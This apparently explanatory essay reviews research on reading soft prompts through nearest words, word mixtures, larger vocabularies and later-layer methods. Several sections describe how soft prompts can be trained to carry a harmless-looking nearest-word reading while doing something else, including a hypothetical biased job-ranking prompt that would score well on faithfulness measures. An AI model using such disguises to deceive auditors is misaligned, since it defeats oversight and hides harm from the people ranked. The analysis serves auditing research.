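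One soft prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, and its nearest words were a complete instruction to write down a conclusion from "Fact 1 and Fact 2". Another graded film reviews with 50.5% accuracy, about as well as an unrestricted soft prompt, and its nearest words were a C++ function that keeps a number between two limits.

In the printed examples that contain errors, several of the wrong words relate to the task. A target sentence about people who are "passive sheep" came out as "terrible sheep" in a soft prompt for SST-5, where "terrible" is a natural name for the lowest grade. The same word turned up in the middle of the C++ function. In soft prompts for AGNews, "Category" replaced an "and", and "Messi" appeared in another reading, perhaps because sport is one of the four topics. This fits what Lester and colleagues saw in T5, where answer labels appeared among the neighbours.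 There are too few printed examples to tell how common such words are, and anyone who wanted a reading without them could discard the runs where they appeared or raise $\gamma$. For some settings of $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.03, the overlap was close to 100% and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Soft prompts that read as random sentences lost 0.6% of their accuracy on average, while those that read as instructions for other tasks lost 2.2%. The loss was larger for instructions on all five datasets. GPT-2 may slightly follow the instruction that a soft prompt is near, and training then has to counteract this. If so, the nearest words have some bearing on the soft prompt's behaviour, though a 2.2% loss is unlikely to deter anyone from using such a prompt.

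The experiments fall short of the hypothesis in other ways too. The hypothesis requires the exact text, but the average overlap is below 100%. It also covers any text, so the hardest text matters most, but the table averages over 62 texts. The team chose texts unrelated to the datasets, so the averages are little evidence about texts that contradict the task. An instruction to give the opposite of the right answer might reduce performance more than an instruction about something else.

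### Longer prompts and larger models

Very short texts were hard to match. On AGNews, the team tried lengths of 4, 7, 14, 28 and 56 tokens. At length 4, soft prompts that kept their accuracy matched less than 60% of the target words. From length 14 onwards, nearly all the words matched and accuracy barely fell. The team suggests that four vectors have too little capacity to both perform the task and match the text.

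The geometry points the same way. Suppose that solving the task takes a total squared movement of $R^2$, spread evenly over the vectors. Each vector then has to move only

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{L}},$$

so 56 vectors each move about 3.7 times less than 4 vectors would, and are more likely to keep their nearest words. The penalty also shrinks, because it averages over positions. That the total stays the same at every length is only a guess, but if it is roughly right, a soft prompt of one to three vectors, like those used for object detection, would be hard to disguise. One with 256 vectors would be easy.

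Disguising the prompt reduced accuracy less in larger models. On SST-2, with an overlap above 98%, accuracy dropped by 1.2% for the GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, 0.5–0.7% for those with 355 and 774 million, and 0.2% for the one with 1.5 billion. Khashabi and colleagues relate this to depth, since a deeper network can do more with a small difference in its input. But the larger GPT-2 models are also wider, which gives training more numbers to adjust in each vector, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also covers only one dataset, and the drops for the smallest and largest models differ by only about one percentage point.

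### True descriptions help no more than irrelevant ones

If the nearest words mattered, a soft prompt should do better when those words describe its task correctly. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five true descriptions for each dataset and repeated the procedure. The resulting soft prompts fell 1.6% short of unrestricted ones on average, compared with about 1.5% for the irrelevant texts. They take this as further evidence that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved".

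That conclusion is too strong, because the irrelevant texts already came within 1.5% of the best available score, so even a perfect description could have gained only that much. The results also vary by dataset. On TREC, true descriptions lowered the score by 0.5% and irrelevant texts by 2.3%, while on Subj the drops were 4.1% and 1.5%. The true descriptions did slightly better than the 32 unrelated instructions alone, which lowered the score by 2.2%. With only five descriptions per dataset, none of these differences means much.

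But for someone judging a soft prompt, good performance on a task is still no evidence that the prompt's nearest words describe that task, because prompts with irrelevant nearest words perform just as well.

### A region for every word

Under Euclidean distance, the nearest-word procedure divides embedding space into a Voronoi diagram, in which the boundary between two tokens' regions is flat and lies halfway between their embeddings.

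Let a vector start at the embedding $e_w$ and move by $\delta$. Another token $v$ becomes closer than $w$ exactly when

$$\delta \cdot u_v > \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_v - e_w \rVert,$$

where $u_v$ is the direction from $e_w$ to $e_v$, with length 1. So a vector leaves its region only by moving far enough towards some other word. Movement in every other direction is free.

A vector moving away from a word is much less likely to head towards another word in GPT-2 Large's 1,280 dimensions than in two. By the chance formula used earlier for starting words, only about 13% of the length of a random movement points towards the best-aligned of the 50,257 tokens. If all other words lay at the same distance from $e_w$, a vector could travel almost four times that distance before its nearest word changed. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, and for some vectors a hub would become the nearest word sooner,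 but the region around a word is still much larger than a two-dimensional drawing suggests.

One region can hold soft prompts for different tasks partly because it has room for many vectors, and partly because the network can respond differently to vectors that are close together. Khashabi and colleagues point out that a soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can amplify a small difference between two vectors. Patel and colleagues add that the model was trained only on real tokens, so it never learned to behave sensibly on the vectors between them.

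A rough calculation shows how effective a small movement can be when training picks its direction. For small movements, the loss changes by about $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. A soft prompt of 14 vectors in GPT-2 Large has $n = 17{,}920$ numbers. Then

$$\text{along the gradient: } \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert, \qquad \text{in a random direction: about } \frac{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

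Moving along the gradient has about 134 times the effect of moving the same distance in a random direction. So nearly all the points around a word could behave much like the word itself, and gradient descent would still find the few that don't. This makes wayward soft prompts easy to train, but poor evidence of how a typical point near the word behaves.

### What the proof covers

An appendix to the paper proves that infinitely many vectors share each nearest word. Take a token with embedding $c_i$, a distance measure $m$, and let $r$ be half the distance from $c_i$ to the closest other embedding. Let $x$ be any vector with $m(x, c_i) < r$. For every other token $j$, the triangle inequality gives

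$$m(x, c_j) \;\ge\; m(c_i, c_j) - m(x, c_i) \;>\; 2r - r \;=\; r \;>\; m(x, c_i),$$

so $x$ is closest to $c_i$. These vectors fill a ball around the embedding, and the ball contains infinitely many points. In the toy vocabulary used earlier, the word closest to B is A, at a distance of 1.12, so every vector within 0.56 of B has B as its nearest word. The ball is only part of the region, since $(2, 1)$ also reads as B from a distance of 1.

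The paper's claim that this holds for any metric (a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and a few other basic rules) is slightly too broad. If any two different points are at distance 1, for example, the "ball" around an embedding contains only that embedding, and a token may have no other vectors. The proof works for Euclidean distance and similar measures, as long as no two tokens share an embedding.

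A more relevant gap is that the main text defines the nearest word by dot product, which isn't a metric. A footnote mentions non-metric distances as an exception, and the appendix describes the earlier projections as Euclidean, so the formal result doesn't cover the main text's definition. The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. If a token has the strictly highest dot product with $x$, it keeps the highest one after a small enough change to $x$, because all the scores change gradually. Every token that can rank first is therefore the nearest word to infinitely many vectors, and Grivas and colleagues found no token in GPT-2 that can't rank first. The same argument works for cosine similarity.

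(Dot product does make the training penalty less reliable. Keeping a vector close to a word doesn't guarantee that the word scores highest, as with A in the toy vocabulary, whose own embedding reads as C. The high overlaps suggest that this rarely happened to the target words.)

A second proposition extends the result to a projection drawn "uniformly" from all possible ways of assigning vectors to tokens. The paper doesn't define "uniformly", but the claim is true if each vector's token is chosen independently, with every token equally likely. The proposition has little practical importance because nobody reads soft prompts with a random projection.

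Neither proposition is about what a soft prompt does. A thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree also gives the same reading for infinitely many temperatures, but it is still useful because those temperatures are nearly the same. Reading a vector by its nearest word fails only if vectors with the same nearest word have very different effects, and the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

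### Prompts made to mislead and ordinary prompts

Khashabi and colleagues built their soft prompts to have misleading readings. Their experiments prove that such prompts exist and are easy to find, but because the cases were constructed deliberately, they can't show how often an ordinary soft prompt's nearest words are misleading. Kongsomjit and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as showing that simple projections are "often misleading".

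Ordinary lists of nearest words seem to fail differently. Patel and colleagues trained soft prompts for a small T5 model on BoolQ and measured the perplexity of their nearest words, which is lower for more predictable text. The nearest words scored between 5.6 and 6.2, compared with 2.5 to 2.8 for natural text. These values are probably logarithms, as perplexities for natural text are rarely so low. A reader learns nothing from a string of unrelated words, but is unlikely to conclude from it that the soft prompt is harmless.

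A soft prompt whose nearest words form a fluent sentence is more unusual. Its vectors probably started at the words of that sentence, and training may have included a penalty for moving away from them. The penalty may be unnecessary, since Zhang and colleagues found that most vectors keep their starting word as their nearest word in ordinary training. Someone could start from a harmless sentence for good reasons or to disguise the soft prompt, and the list of nearest words would look the same.

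### Evidence from newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even its largest version is tiny by current standards. Nobody appears to have repeated the construction on a model from 2025 or 2026. Kongsomjit and colleagues, who work with Llama-3.1-8B, treat the result as established and don't retest it.

The trend across the four sizes of GPT-2 suggests that the construction would work at least as well on larger models. But current models, unlike GPT-2, have been trained extensively to follow instructions, so an instruction close to the vectors might interfere more with the task. Instructions reduced performance more than other text did in the original experiments, which could be a faint sign of this interference.

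Some recent results support parts of the hypothesis, though the experiments were not designed to test it. Zhang and colleagues trained soft prompts that recovered most of the gains from reinforcement learning, while nearly all the vectors still read as their starting words. Effective soft prompts therefore exist within the regions of words that were not chosen to suit the task, in models with billions of parameters. In the arithmetic experiment in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the soft prompts for addition and multiplication had the same reading, the musical symbol repeated ten times. The same regions thus contained working soft prompts for both operations, without any penalty to keep them there.

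These readings were meaningless, though. No one has tested on current models whether a soft prompt can keep a sensible sentence, chosen in advance, as its reading with as little loss in task performance. The original experiment needed about six minutes of computing for each soft prompt, so most research groups should be able to repeat it on a model with a few billion parameters.

### What a harmless word list is worth to an auditor

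Take the hypothetical company from earlier, which sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and supplies its nearest words as a description. How much should a harmless description reassure the customer? By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{list})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{list})} = \frac{P(\text{list} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{list} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}.$$

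A supplier with something to hide can produce the harmless list about as easily as an honest one can. The first factor on the right is then close to 1, and the customer should be about as worried as before reading the list. But few suppliers would fake an incriminating list, so any alarming words among the nearest ones are worth investigating.

The customer is also unlikely to notice the small loss of accuracy. The disguise lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 0.5 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.9 points for an accuracy of 92% on 1,000 test examples. And the customer doesn't have the unrestricted soft prompt for comparison.

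One measure of faithfulness that Patel and colleagues propose is the average squared distance from each vector to its nearest word. With Euclidean distance, and as long as the target words are the nearest ones, this equals the penalty that Khashabi and colleagues minimise. Their training directly improves the soft prompt's score on this measure, so a disguised soft prompt would look more faithful than an undisguised one trained without the penalty.

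A misleading prompt is much harder to get past the replacement test, which puts the nearest words into the model in place of the vectors. The test would expose the news prompt at once, because an instruction about combining two facts won't make GPT-2 sort news stories with 89% accuracy. The job applicant prompt would be harder to catch, because its nearest words might describe the task correctly and omit only the bias. The text and the soft prompt would then rank most applicants the same way, and the test would reveal the difference only if it included applicants from the group affected by the bias. Khashabi and colleagues didn't build a soft prompt of this kind, but it might be easier to make than the ones they did build, because the vectors would need to change only part of what the text already asks for.

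An unreadable list doesn't prove bad intentions either. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses soft prompts to hide the wording of a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model) while keeping its effect. A company might do this just to stop competitors from copying its instructions.

The customer could avoid the problem by refusing the vectors and using their nearest words as the prompt. The supplier can't misrepresent those words if the model receives nothing else, but most of the benefit of training would probably be lost. The customer would also still have to test the prompt, because readable text doesn't always reveal its effect. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes text prompts with irrelevant content that steer models towards correct answers, wrong answers or particular kinds of number. The effect was clearest in the Qwen models, where it seemed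 to grow with model size, but it was less consistent for more complicated behaviour.

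## Whether a larger vocabulary helps

Most of the readings described so far could use only the model's own tokens. Zhou and colleagues suspected that CoOp's vectors encode meanings CLIP has no word for, so one remedy is to offer more words. One could use a model with more tokens, compare the vectors with an outside list of words and phrases, describe each vector as a mixture of words, or coin a new word for it.

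### Models with more tokens

CLIP and GPT-2 have about 50,000 tokens each, while many current models, such as Llama 3, have more than 100,000. A larger vocabulary adds whole words without removing fragments, because byte-pair encoding keeps the pieces it merges. It can gain "human", for example, and still contain "hu". Many of the extra tokens are also for other languages or programming code. The top tokens for the "concise answers" prompt described earlier were words from English, Bengali, Chinese and Korean, but they were no more useful than fragments for identifying the task.

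The published lists suggest that vocabulary size isn't the main cause of fragments. In *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained three vectors on each of four datasets for BERT, a Google text model that fills in blanks. BERT has only 30,522 tokens, yet none of the 60 listed as nearest neighbours is a fragment, compared with about nine of 44 in the first rows of CoOp's table. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks, models and training methods differ. BERT's neighbours are also hardly more informative, even though they aren't fragments. On the two film-review datasets, 29 of the 30 are stop words or full stops.

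Other published readings can't show whether a larger vocabulary helps, because their lists of nearest words depend on which words the researchers chose, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Khashabi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 prompts to stay near chosen sentences. In the recent models that Zhang and colleagues examined, most vectors stay nearest to the words they started from.

A larger vocabulary can also contain more barely trained tokens. Land and Bartolo found a higher share of them in Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 32B than in Llama 2 7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, though three models don't establish a trend.

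### Lists of whole words and phrases

An outside word list, such as a dictionary, contains no word fragments and can include phrases like "paw print". But the nearest-word procedure needs one vector for each candidate, and the embedding matrix has no single vector for a word that the tokenizer splits. If the tokenizer splits "mystery" into "my" and "stery", the word enters the model as two vectors, so someone has to make a single vector for it before it can be a candidate.

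The simplest way to get a single vector for a word or phrase made of several pieces is to average the pieces' embeddings. This loses their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. The pieces may also have little to do with the word's meaning, as with "my" in "mystery".

Averaging also makes long phrases into hubs. Suppose, as before, that every embedding is the sum of a shared direction and a remainder of the same length, and that the remainders are perpendicular to the shared direction and to each other. Averaging $m$ pieces keeps the shared direction but shrinks the remainder by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. The phrase's cosine with an unrelated token is then

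$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,(1 + 1/m)}}.$$

If a soft prompt vector contains as much of the shared direction as an ordinary token does, its expected cosine similarity to an unrelated entry is 0.50 for a single token, 0.58 for two pieces and 0.63 for four, so unrelated four-piece phrases would rank above unrelated single words. Subtracting the average embedding first and rescaling the results would remove this advantage.

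Another way is to run the phrase through the model and take one of its internal vectors. This preserves word order and lets the pieces of "mystery" combine into something with the right meaning. But the vector comes from a later layer, where directions can represent different things than they do at the input, so its cosine with a soft prompt vector may mean very little. The vector also depends on which layer it comes from and on any text around the phrase.

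A third way is to borrow word vectors from another source and map them into the model's space. With $f_w$ for the outside vector of word $w$, one fits a matrix $W$ on words that are single tokens in the model,

$$W = \arg\min_{W} \sum_{w} \lVert W f_w - e_w \rVert^2,$$

and then uses $W f_v$ for each missing word $v$. This should place a missing word near words with similar uses. However, whole-word tokens are mostly common words, so the map learns from common words and has to extrapolate to rare ones. Where the outside vectors predict the embeddings poorly, a least-squares fit stays close to the average, which again creates hubs. The map also can't supply anything the model has learned about a word that the outside vectors lack.

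The model never received any of these constructed vectors in training. A replacement test would normally insert the phrase as ordinary tokens, so it would test a different input from the vector the search compared with the soft prompt. A three-token phrase would also take three positions where the soft prompt had one.

### More candidates bring more coincidences

Suppose that someone solves these problems and compares CLIP's soft prompts with a list of ten million words and phrases. For CLIP's own tokens, the chance formula used earlier put the best cosine of a random direction at about 0.21. For the longer list, it gives

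$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 10{,}000{,}000}{512}} \approx 0.25.$$

(A more exact calculation gives roughly 0.18 and 0.23.) With 200 times as many candidates, the nearest one accounts for about 6% of the vector's squared length instead of 4%. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 by chance would take about $6 \times 10^{27}$ candidates.

A larger vocabulary also gives the reader many more chances to find a word that seems apt. About 200 times as many words pass a given cosine threshold in the large list as in the small one, so if two words passed before, about 400 pass now. If 2% of words seem relevant to any given task, about eight of those 400 will, and the reader can choose among them.

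Phrases make this worse because a reader can see a connection in any of their words. At the same 2% rate per word, replacing 16 single words with 16 three-word phrases raises the probability of at least one chance match from 28% to 62%, if the words are independent.

The calculation is again idealised, because real words and learned vectors are not random directions. If a soft prompt vector encodes a concept that CLIP's vocabulary lacks, adding the right phrase could raise the best cosine far above 0.25. New candidates can matter, since some of the nearest image patches in the detection study showed an object that no nearby word named.

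The calculation is therefore most useful as a baseline. To test the conjecture about meanings beyond the vocabulary, one could take CoOp's vectors and random vectors of the same lengths, and find the nearest neighbours of both in the same large list. If the learned vectors had much closer neighbours than the random ones, and this difference hadn't appeared with CLIP's own tokens, the result would support the conjecture. If the larger list only brought the neighbours closer by the same few hundredths for both kinds of vector, the conjecture would probably be wrong.

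### Mixtures of words

A vector that lies between several words might be better described by all of them. The usual way to find such a mixture is to give each word $w$ a weight $r_w$ and solve

$$\min_{r \ge 0} \; \Big\lVert p - \sum_{w} r_w e_w \Big\rVert + \lambda \sum_{w} r_w.$$

The first term rewards closeness to the soft prompt vector $p$. The second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to nearly zero, so a reader sees only a few words.

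Ju and colleagues add a penalty for each word. They put the word into BERT on its own and compare the output with the output BERT gives for the soft prompt. The larger the difference, the larger the penalty. To save time, they consider only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the dataset.

Some mixture of words is always at least as close to the vector as the nearest word is. This is trivial, since the nearest word is itself a mixture, with a weight of 1 on that word and 0 on the rest.

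The harder problem is that many mixtures fit equally well. In the toy vocabulary of A at $(1, 0.5)$, B at $(2, 0)$ and C at $(3, -1)$,

$$0.8\,A + 0.4\,C = (0.8 + 1.2,\; 0.4 - 0.4) = (2, 0) = B.$$

So even the embedding of an actual word has an exact reading that doesn't include the word. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions. If weights can be negative and the 1,500 words span the space, there are 732 independent ways to change the weights without changing the vector. Requiring positive weights narrows the choice, but more than one set of weights may still remain, as the toy example shows.

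The penalty on total weight does select one mixture, but partly for reasons unrelated to meaning. It selects B alone, which has a total weight of 1, over A and C together, which have a total weight of 1.2. It generally favours words with long embeddings because they cover the same distance with less weight, and in some models the length of an embedding mostly reflects how common the word is.

The team also tested the method on known answers by treating nine ordinary words, in three prompts of three, as if they were learned vectors. For six of them, the true word received 22–41% of the weight. "Exactly" got 0.9%, "drama" 4.5% and "cat" 1.3%. The method replaced "exactly" and "drama" with near-synonyms, including "completely" and "film", but it produced a jumble for "cat", which Ju and colleagues attribute to the word's irrelevance to film reviews. The plain nearest-word procedure would have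 identified all nine, because each vector was exactly a word's embedding. Failing on an irrelevant word is a serious weakness for an auditor, because an audit should find unexpected words.

On real soft prompts, though, mixtures did much better than nearest words. The table shows accuracies after training with 100 examples per class, and the last column shows the gain from the random prompt.

| Dataset | Random prompt | Nearest words | Mixture | Soft prompt | Share of gain kept by the mixture |
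|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49.9 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 78.4 | 89% |
| IMDB (longer film reviews) | 51.8 | 50.1 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 76% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 50.4 | 50.1 | 69.7 | 78.1 | 70% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 39.7 | 49.6 | 74.2 | 86.5 | 74% |

The mixtures were only slightly closer to the soft prompts than the nearest words were, with an average squared distance 4–11% lower. The improvement therefore probably comes from the penalty that favours words with similar effects.

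This is a weaker test than replacing the soft prompt with text. BERT received the weighted sum of the embeddings, which is still a soft prompt, although each part of it is labeled with a word. Text can't express a weight such as 0.87 on "something". All the results also come from a single random seed.

A better argument for the mixtures is that their weights also work in other models. To transfer a soft prompt, the team applied its weights to another model's embeddings of the same words. This step doesn't use the original vectors, so any benefit that transfers has to come from the words and their weights. Across four datasets and three larger models, the transferred mixtures averaged 75.4% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the nearest words, 61.6% for random prompts and 71.4% for short text prompts from an automatic search. The words must therefore carry some information about the task.

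The mixtures are still hard to read. On SST-2, the words with the largest weights for one vector are "quality", "drama", "dark" and "taste". On AGNews, the top words for the three vectors are "Free", "future" and "should". These suggest news less than the vectors' nearest tokens do ("National", "government" and "2004"). Four of the 60 published mixture words are fragments, such as "##ness", while none of the nearest tokens were.

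Ju and colleagues used the word "taste" to predict a flaw. They suspected that the film-review prompt responded to praise or blame of anything, so they added a sentence about delicious food to negative reviews and one about unpalatable food to positive reviews. With a soft prompt trained on the full dataset, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 2.5%. This shows that the flaw is real, but not that reading the prompt was necessary to find it. A sentence about pleasant weather might have worked just as well, and the team didn't test sentences without words from the mixtures.

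### More words in the mixture

Ju and colleagues also varied the number of words available, but they trained new mixtures directly on each task instead of rereading existing soft prompts. With the full datasets, average accuracy over the four tasks was 84.7% with 500 words, 85.7% with 768, 84.8% with 1,000 and 85.4% with 1,500, while ordinary soft prompts reached 89.2%. The differences between vocabulary sizes are small enough to be noise.

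Chen, Li and He (2024), in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, cite these figures as evidence that a larger vocabulary doesn't improve performance. The figures support this claim for the range they cover, but they provide little evidence about larger lists or about readability. Once the words span all 768 dimensions, mixtures with positive or negative weights can already produce every vector. More words can't add to what the mixtures can produce, but they could still make a reading clearer.

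Chen and colleagues object that lists of single words have no coherent meaning and are full of stop words, so they use sentences. GPT-4o writes descriptions of each class, and an algorithm selects a varied set. BERT or GPT-2 then encodes each sentence as a vector, and the method mixes these vectors to replace the soft prompt. With one prompt vector in BERT-Large, averaged over several training set sizes, the sentence mixtures scored lower than the original soft prompts on SST-2 (75.2% versus 77.3%) and AGNews (77.1% versus 78.0%), but higher on IMDB (80.1% versus 77.6%).

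The sentences read well, but they may not describe the soft prompt, for two reasons. After encoding the sentences, the method trains their vectors as well as the weights, and no term in the loss keeps a vector close to its sentence. The paper's proof that a suitable mixture always exists also lets the vectors take any value, so one can simply set them equal to the soft prompt's own vectors.

The other problem is that the method considers only explanations written for the story's own class. For a sports story, it ranks only sentences that GPT-4o wrote about sports, so the explanation will look apt even if the soft prompt responds to something else. The method can also choose a poor match within the class. For a business story about oil prices, the top explanation was "Breaking news on mergers and acquisitions."

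More sentences didn't help either. With two prompt vectors in BERT-Large, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 74.5% with ten sentences per class to 53.9% with twenty, little better than guessing. The larger set could in principle do at least as well by giving the extra sentences no weight, so the drop looks like a training problem. *Continuous Prompt Generation from Linear Combination of Discrete Prompt Embeddings* (2023) also mixes longer texts, but those texts are handwritten prompts.

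### New words for concepts that lack one

If a soft prompt has learned a concept that people have no word for, a dictionary of any size may fail to name it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words. They argue that machines' concepts differ from people's, and that even a familiar label can mislead. For example, an internal signal that correlates with positive and negative reviews may differ from what people mean by "sentiment", and a new name would remind researchers to check whether it does.

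The method adds a word to the vocabulary and trains only its embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to requests that contain the word. Users can put the new word anywhere in a normal sentence, whereas an ordinary soft prompt precedes every input. When the input doesn't contain the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

In one experiment, the team tried to capture a concept from the model itself. Gemma, an open model from Google, wrote several answers to each request and scored them. The team then trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they instead used "extremely not", a phrase that never occurred in training, the average was 3.2. In the published example of that case, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe. Refusals were often among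 its lowest-scoring answers.

This suggests that a learned vector can combine with ordinary words and that its use can reveal something about its meaning. But the main results don't include the same requests with the ordinary word "good", so we can't tell how much the new word added.

In another experiment, the new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, its chance of having named the right number was only about 20%. Adding the new word to the request raised that chance considerably. The researchers knew the concept in advance, so the result shows that a vector can hold it but doesn't show that anyone could have identified it from the vector.

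A new word gives a concept a name, but people still have to learn what it means from examples. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description may be long and clumsy. The existing vocabulary may therefore lack only a short name for the concept.

Nearest words are unlikely to provide that description. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), starts each new embedding from an existing word unrelated to the concept. If these embeddings keep their starting words as neighbours as often as soft prompts do, their nearest words will usually be irrelevant. The training examples are much more informative. For one concept they average 1,512 words, while Gemma's default answers average 778, so a reader can easily guess that the new word means "long".

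### What a longer list leaves unsolved

A list of whole words removes fragments, and a list that includes phrases can supply many of the missing words. Hubs remain, and averaged phrases may add more.

A longer list also divides the space into slightly smaller regions. In CLIP's 512 dimensions, going from 49,000 to ten million random candidates reduces the typical angle between an arbitrary vector and its nearest candidate from about 78 degrees to 75. Infinitely many vectors still share each reading, and they can have different effects.

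A larger vocabulary would probably not make it much harder to disguise a soft prompt. Khashabi and colleagues used only GPT-2's own tokens, but their method could target phrases from an auditor's list in the same way. With the added phrases, a smaller movement of the prompt might change which phrase is nearest, but the new one would often be a close paraphrase, such as "good movie" for "good film", so the description would look just as harmless.

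Adding words can also improve Patel and colleagues' distance measure of faithfulness, even if the words are nonsense. As long as the longer list contains all the old tokens, the distance from a vector to its nearest candidate can only shrink or stay the same.

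## Reading the prompt from later layers or as generated text

Every reading so far compares the vectors as they enter the model, but the meaning of an ordinary word often takes shape only in later layers. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) followed the last word of "Alexander the Great" through the layers of a language model. Early states of that word led the model to describe Great Britain, somewhat later states led it to describe the Great Depression, and only still later ones led it to describe Alexander. The embedding of "Great" would not have pointed to him. A soft prompt's meaning could also take shape in later layers, so several methods read the prompt there or have a model describe it in sentences.

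### What the model's inner states contain

A language model keeps one vector for each position in its input and updates it at every layer. The updated vector is called a hidden state. Write $h_i^\ell$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Most current language models let a position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so if the soft prompt comes first,

$$h_i^\ell = F_\ell(p_1, \dots, p_i),$$

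where the frozen model determines $F_\ell$. The user's question doesn't appear in this formula, so the hidden states at the prompt's positions are the same for every question. The first position reflects only the first vector, while the last can combine all of them.

The soft prompt affects the rest of the input only through these hidden states, so they are a sensible place to look. The model computes them from the prompt vectors, so they can't contain anything about the training that the vectors lacked, but processing may bring out something that was hard to see at the input. Processing also adds the model's own associations, so a reading from a later layer partly reflects the model as well as the prompt.

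### The logit lens

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its final hidden state by an output matrix $W_U$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to earlier hidden states:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U h_i^\ell).$$

The reading consists of the tokens with the highest probabilities. In GPT-2, which uses one matrix for input and output, applying this method to the raw soft prompt vectors ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the dot-product procedure.

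The output layer predicts what comes next, which may not be what the state represents. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads images, where the logit lens returned "potato" for a part of an image showing the word "couch". With a soft prompt, the predicted next token could be a useful clue if the vectors resembled an unfinished instruction such as "classify this review as positive or". After a finished instruction, it might be only a line break. Prompt tuning also ignores the model's predictions at the prompt's own positions, so training does not reward informative predictions there.

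The logit lens usually works best in late layers, where the states are close in form to the output matrix's usual input. Late layers are an awkward place to read a soft prompt, though, because the state that leaves the last layer affects only the prediction at its own position, which nobody uses, and doesn't reach later positions. A variant called the tuned lens first applies a learned correction, $A^\ell h + b^\ell$, that makes earlier states resemble final ones. Krojer and colleagues found that it didn't help with images. For soft prompts, a correction fitted on ordinary text may also work poorly because the vectors are far from any text.

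The logit lens can't be applied directly to CLIP or T5, the models behind the two best-known sets of word lists. CLIP's text encoder has no layer that predicts tokens. In T5, the soft prompt enters the encoder, and the model never passes the encoder's states through the output matrix.

Where the method does apply, running an untrained soft prompt of the same length would show which tokens the model predicts at those positions regardless of the task. Only tokens that appear after training, and not with prompts trained for other tasks, would be very informative about the soft prompt.

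### Comparing states with words in real sentences

LatentLens replaces the output matrix with stored hidden states of words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million image captions through a language model and stored the hidden states of the captions' words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 for each vocabulary token. To read an unknown state, they find the stored states with the highest cosine similarity and return the matching words with their captions. For one part of a picture of a church tower, the method returned "clocks", from a caption about a large tower with clocks.

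This also removes word fragments from the readings. If the nearest state belongs to a piece of "belfry", the caption supplies the rest of the word.

The method was tested on visual tokens, the vectors that represent patches of an image inside a language model. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five nearest words for each token fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of visual tokens met this criterion, compared with 32% when using the nearest words in the embedding matrix and 24% when using the logit lens. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples.

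The scores need a baseline, because five words give five chances of an accidental match. If the judge accepted 5% of unrelated words, 23% of visual tokens would pass by chance, which is about the figure for the logit lens. Asking the judge to compare each reading with the wrong image would measure the chance rate directly, though chance is unlikely to explain 68%.

Visual tokens entering the model were often closest to word states from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, and not to input embeddings. This is the most suggestive result for soft prompts, because if their vectors behaved the same way, the nearest-word procedure would be comparing them with the wrong set of vectors. But Krojer and colleagues didn't test soft prompts and mention them only as a possible extension. Visual tokens are also an easier case. In the team's own models, a small network learned to produce them from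 about 96,000 captioned images, so they had to carry content that could go into a caption. A soft prompt trained on one classification task doesn't have to carry such content.

LatentLens generates no text, so it can't make up an explanation, but the choice of sentences limits what it can find. If the sentences were image captions, it would match even a soft prompt for arithmetic to scenes and objects, and if they were task instructions, every soft prompt would seem to contain an instruction. A test on soft prompts would therefore need to include untrained prompts and prompts for other tasks, all compared with the same sentences. The LatentLens paper doesn't study whether the method's readings predict what a model does.

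### Copying states into another prompt

Patchscopes makes the model write the description. It involves two runs, one on the text to be examined and the other on a text that asks about it:

1. Run the model on the first text and save the hidden state $h_i^\ell$.
2. If necessary, transform it with a function $f$, for example to fit a different model.
3. Run the model on the second text up to layer $\ell^*$.
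4. Replace the hidden state at a chosen position $i^*$ with the saved one, and let the model continue.

In symbols, the replacement is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell).$$

The second text might be "Tell me facts about X", with the saved state in place of X. It might also be a list in which each word is repeated, so that the model tends to repeat the unknown word too. The logit lens is the special case in which the saved state goes straight to the last layer unchanged. Patchscopes lets the model process the state further, so it can often read earlier layers that the logit lens can't.

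The further processing can also add information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer doesn't show that the saved state contained all of it. If a state contains only "France" and the second text is a question about the capital, the model can supply "Paris" itself.

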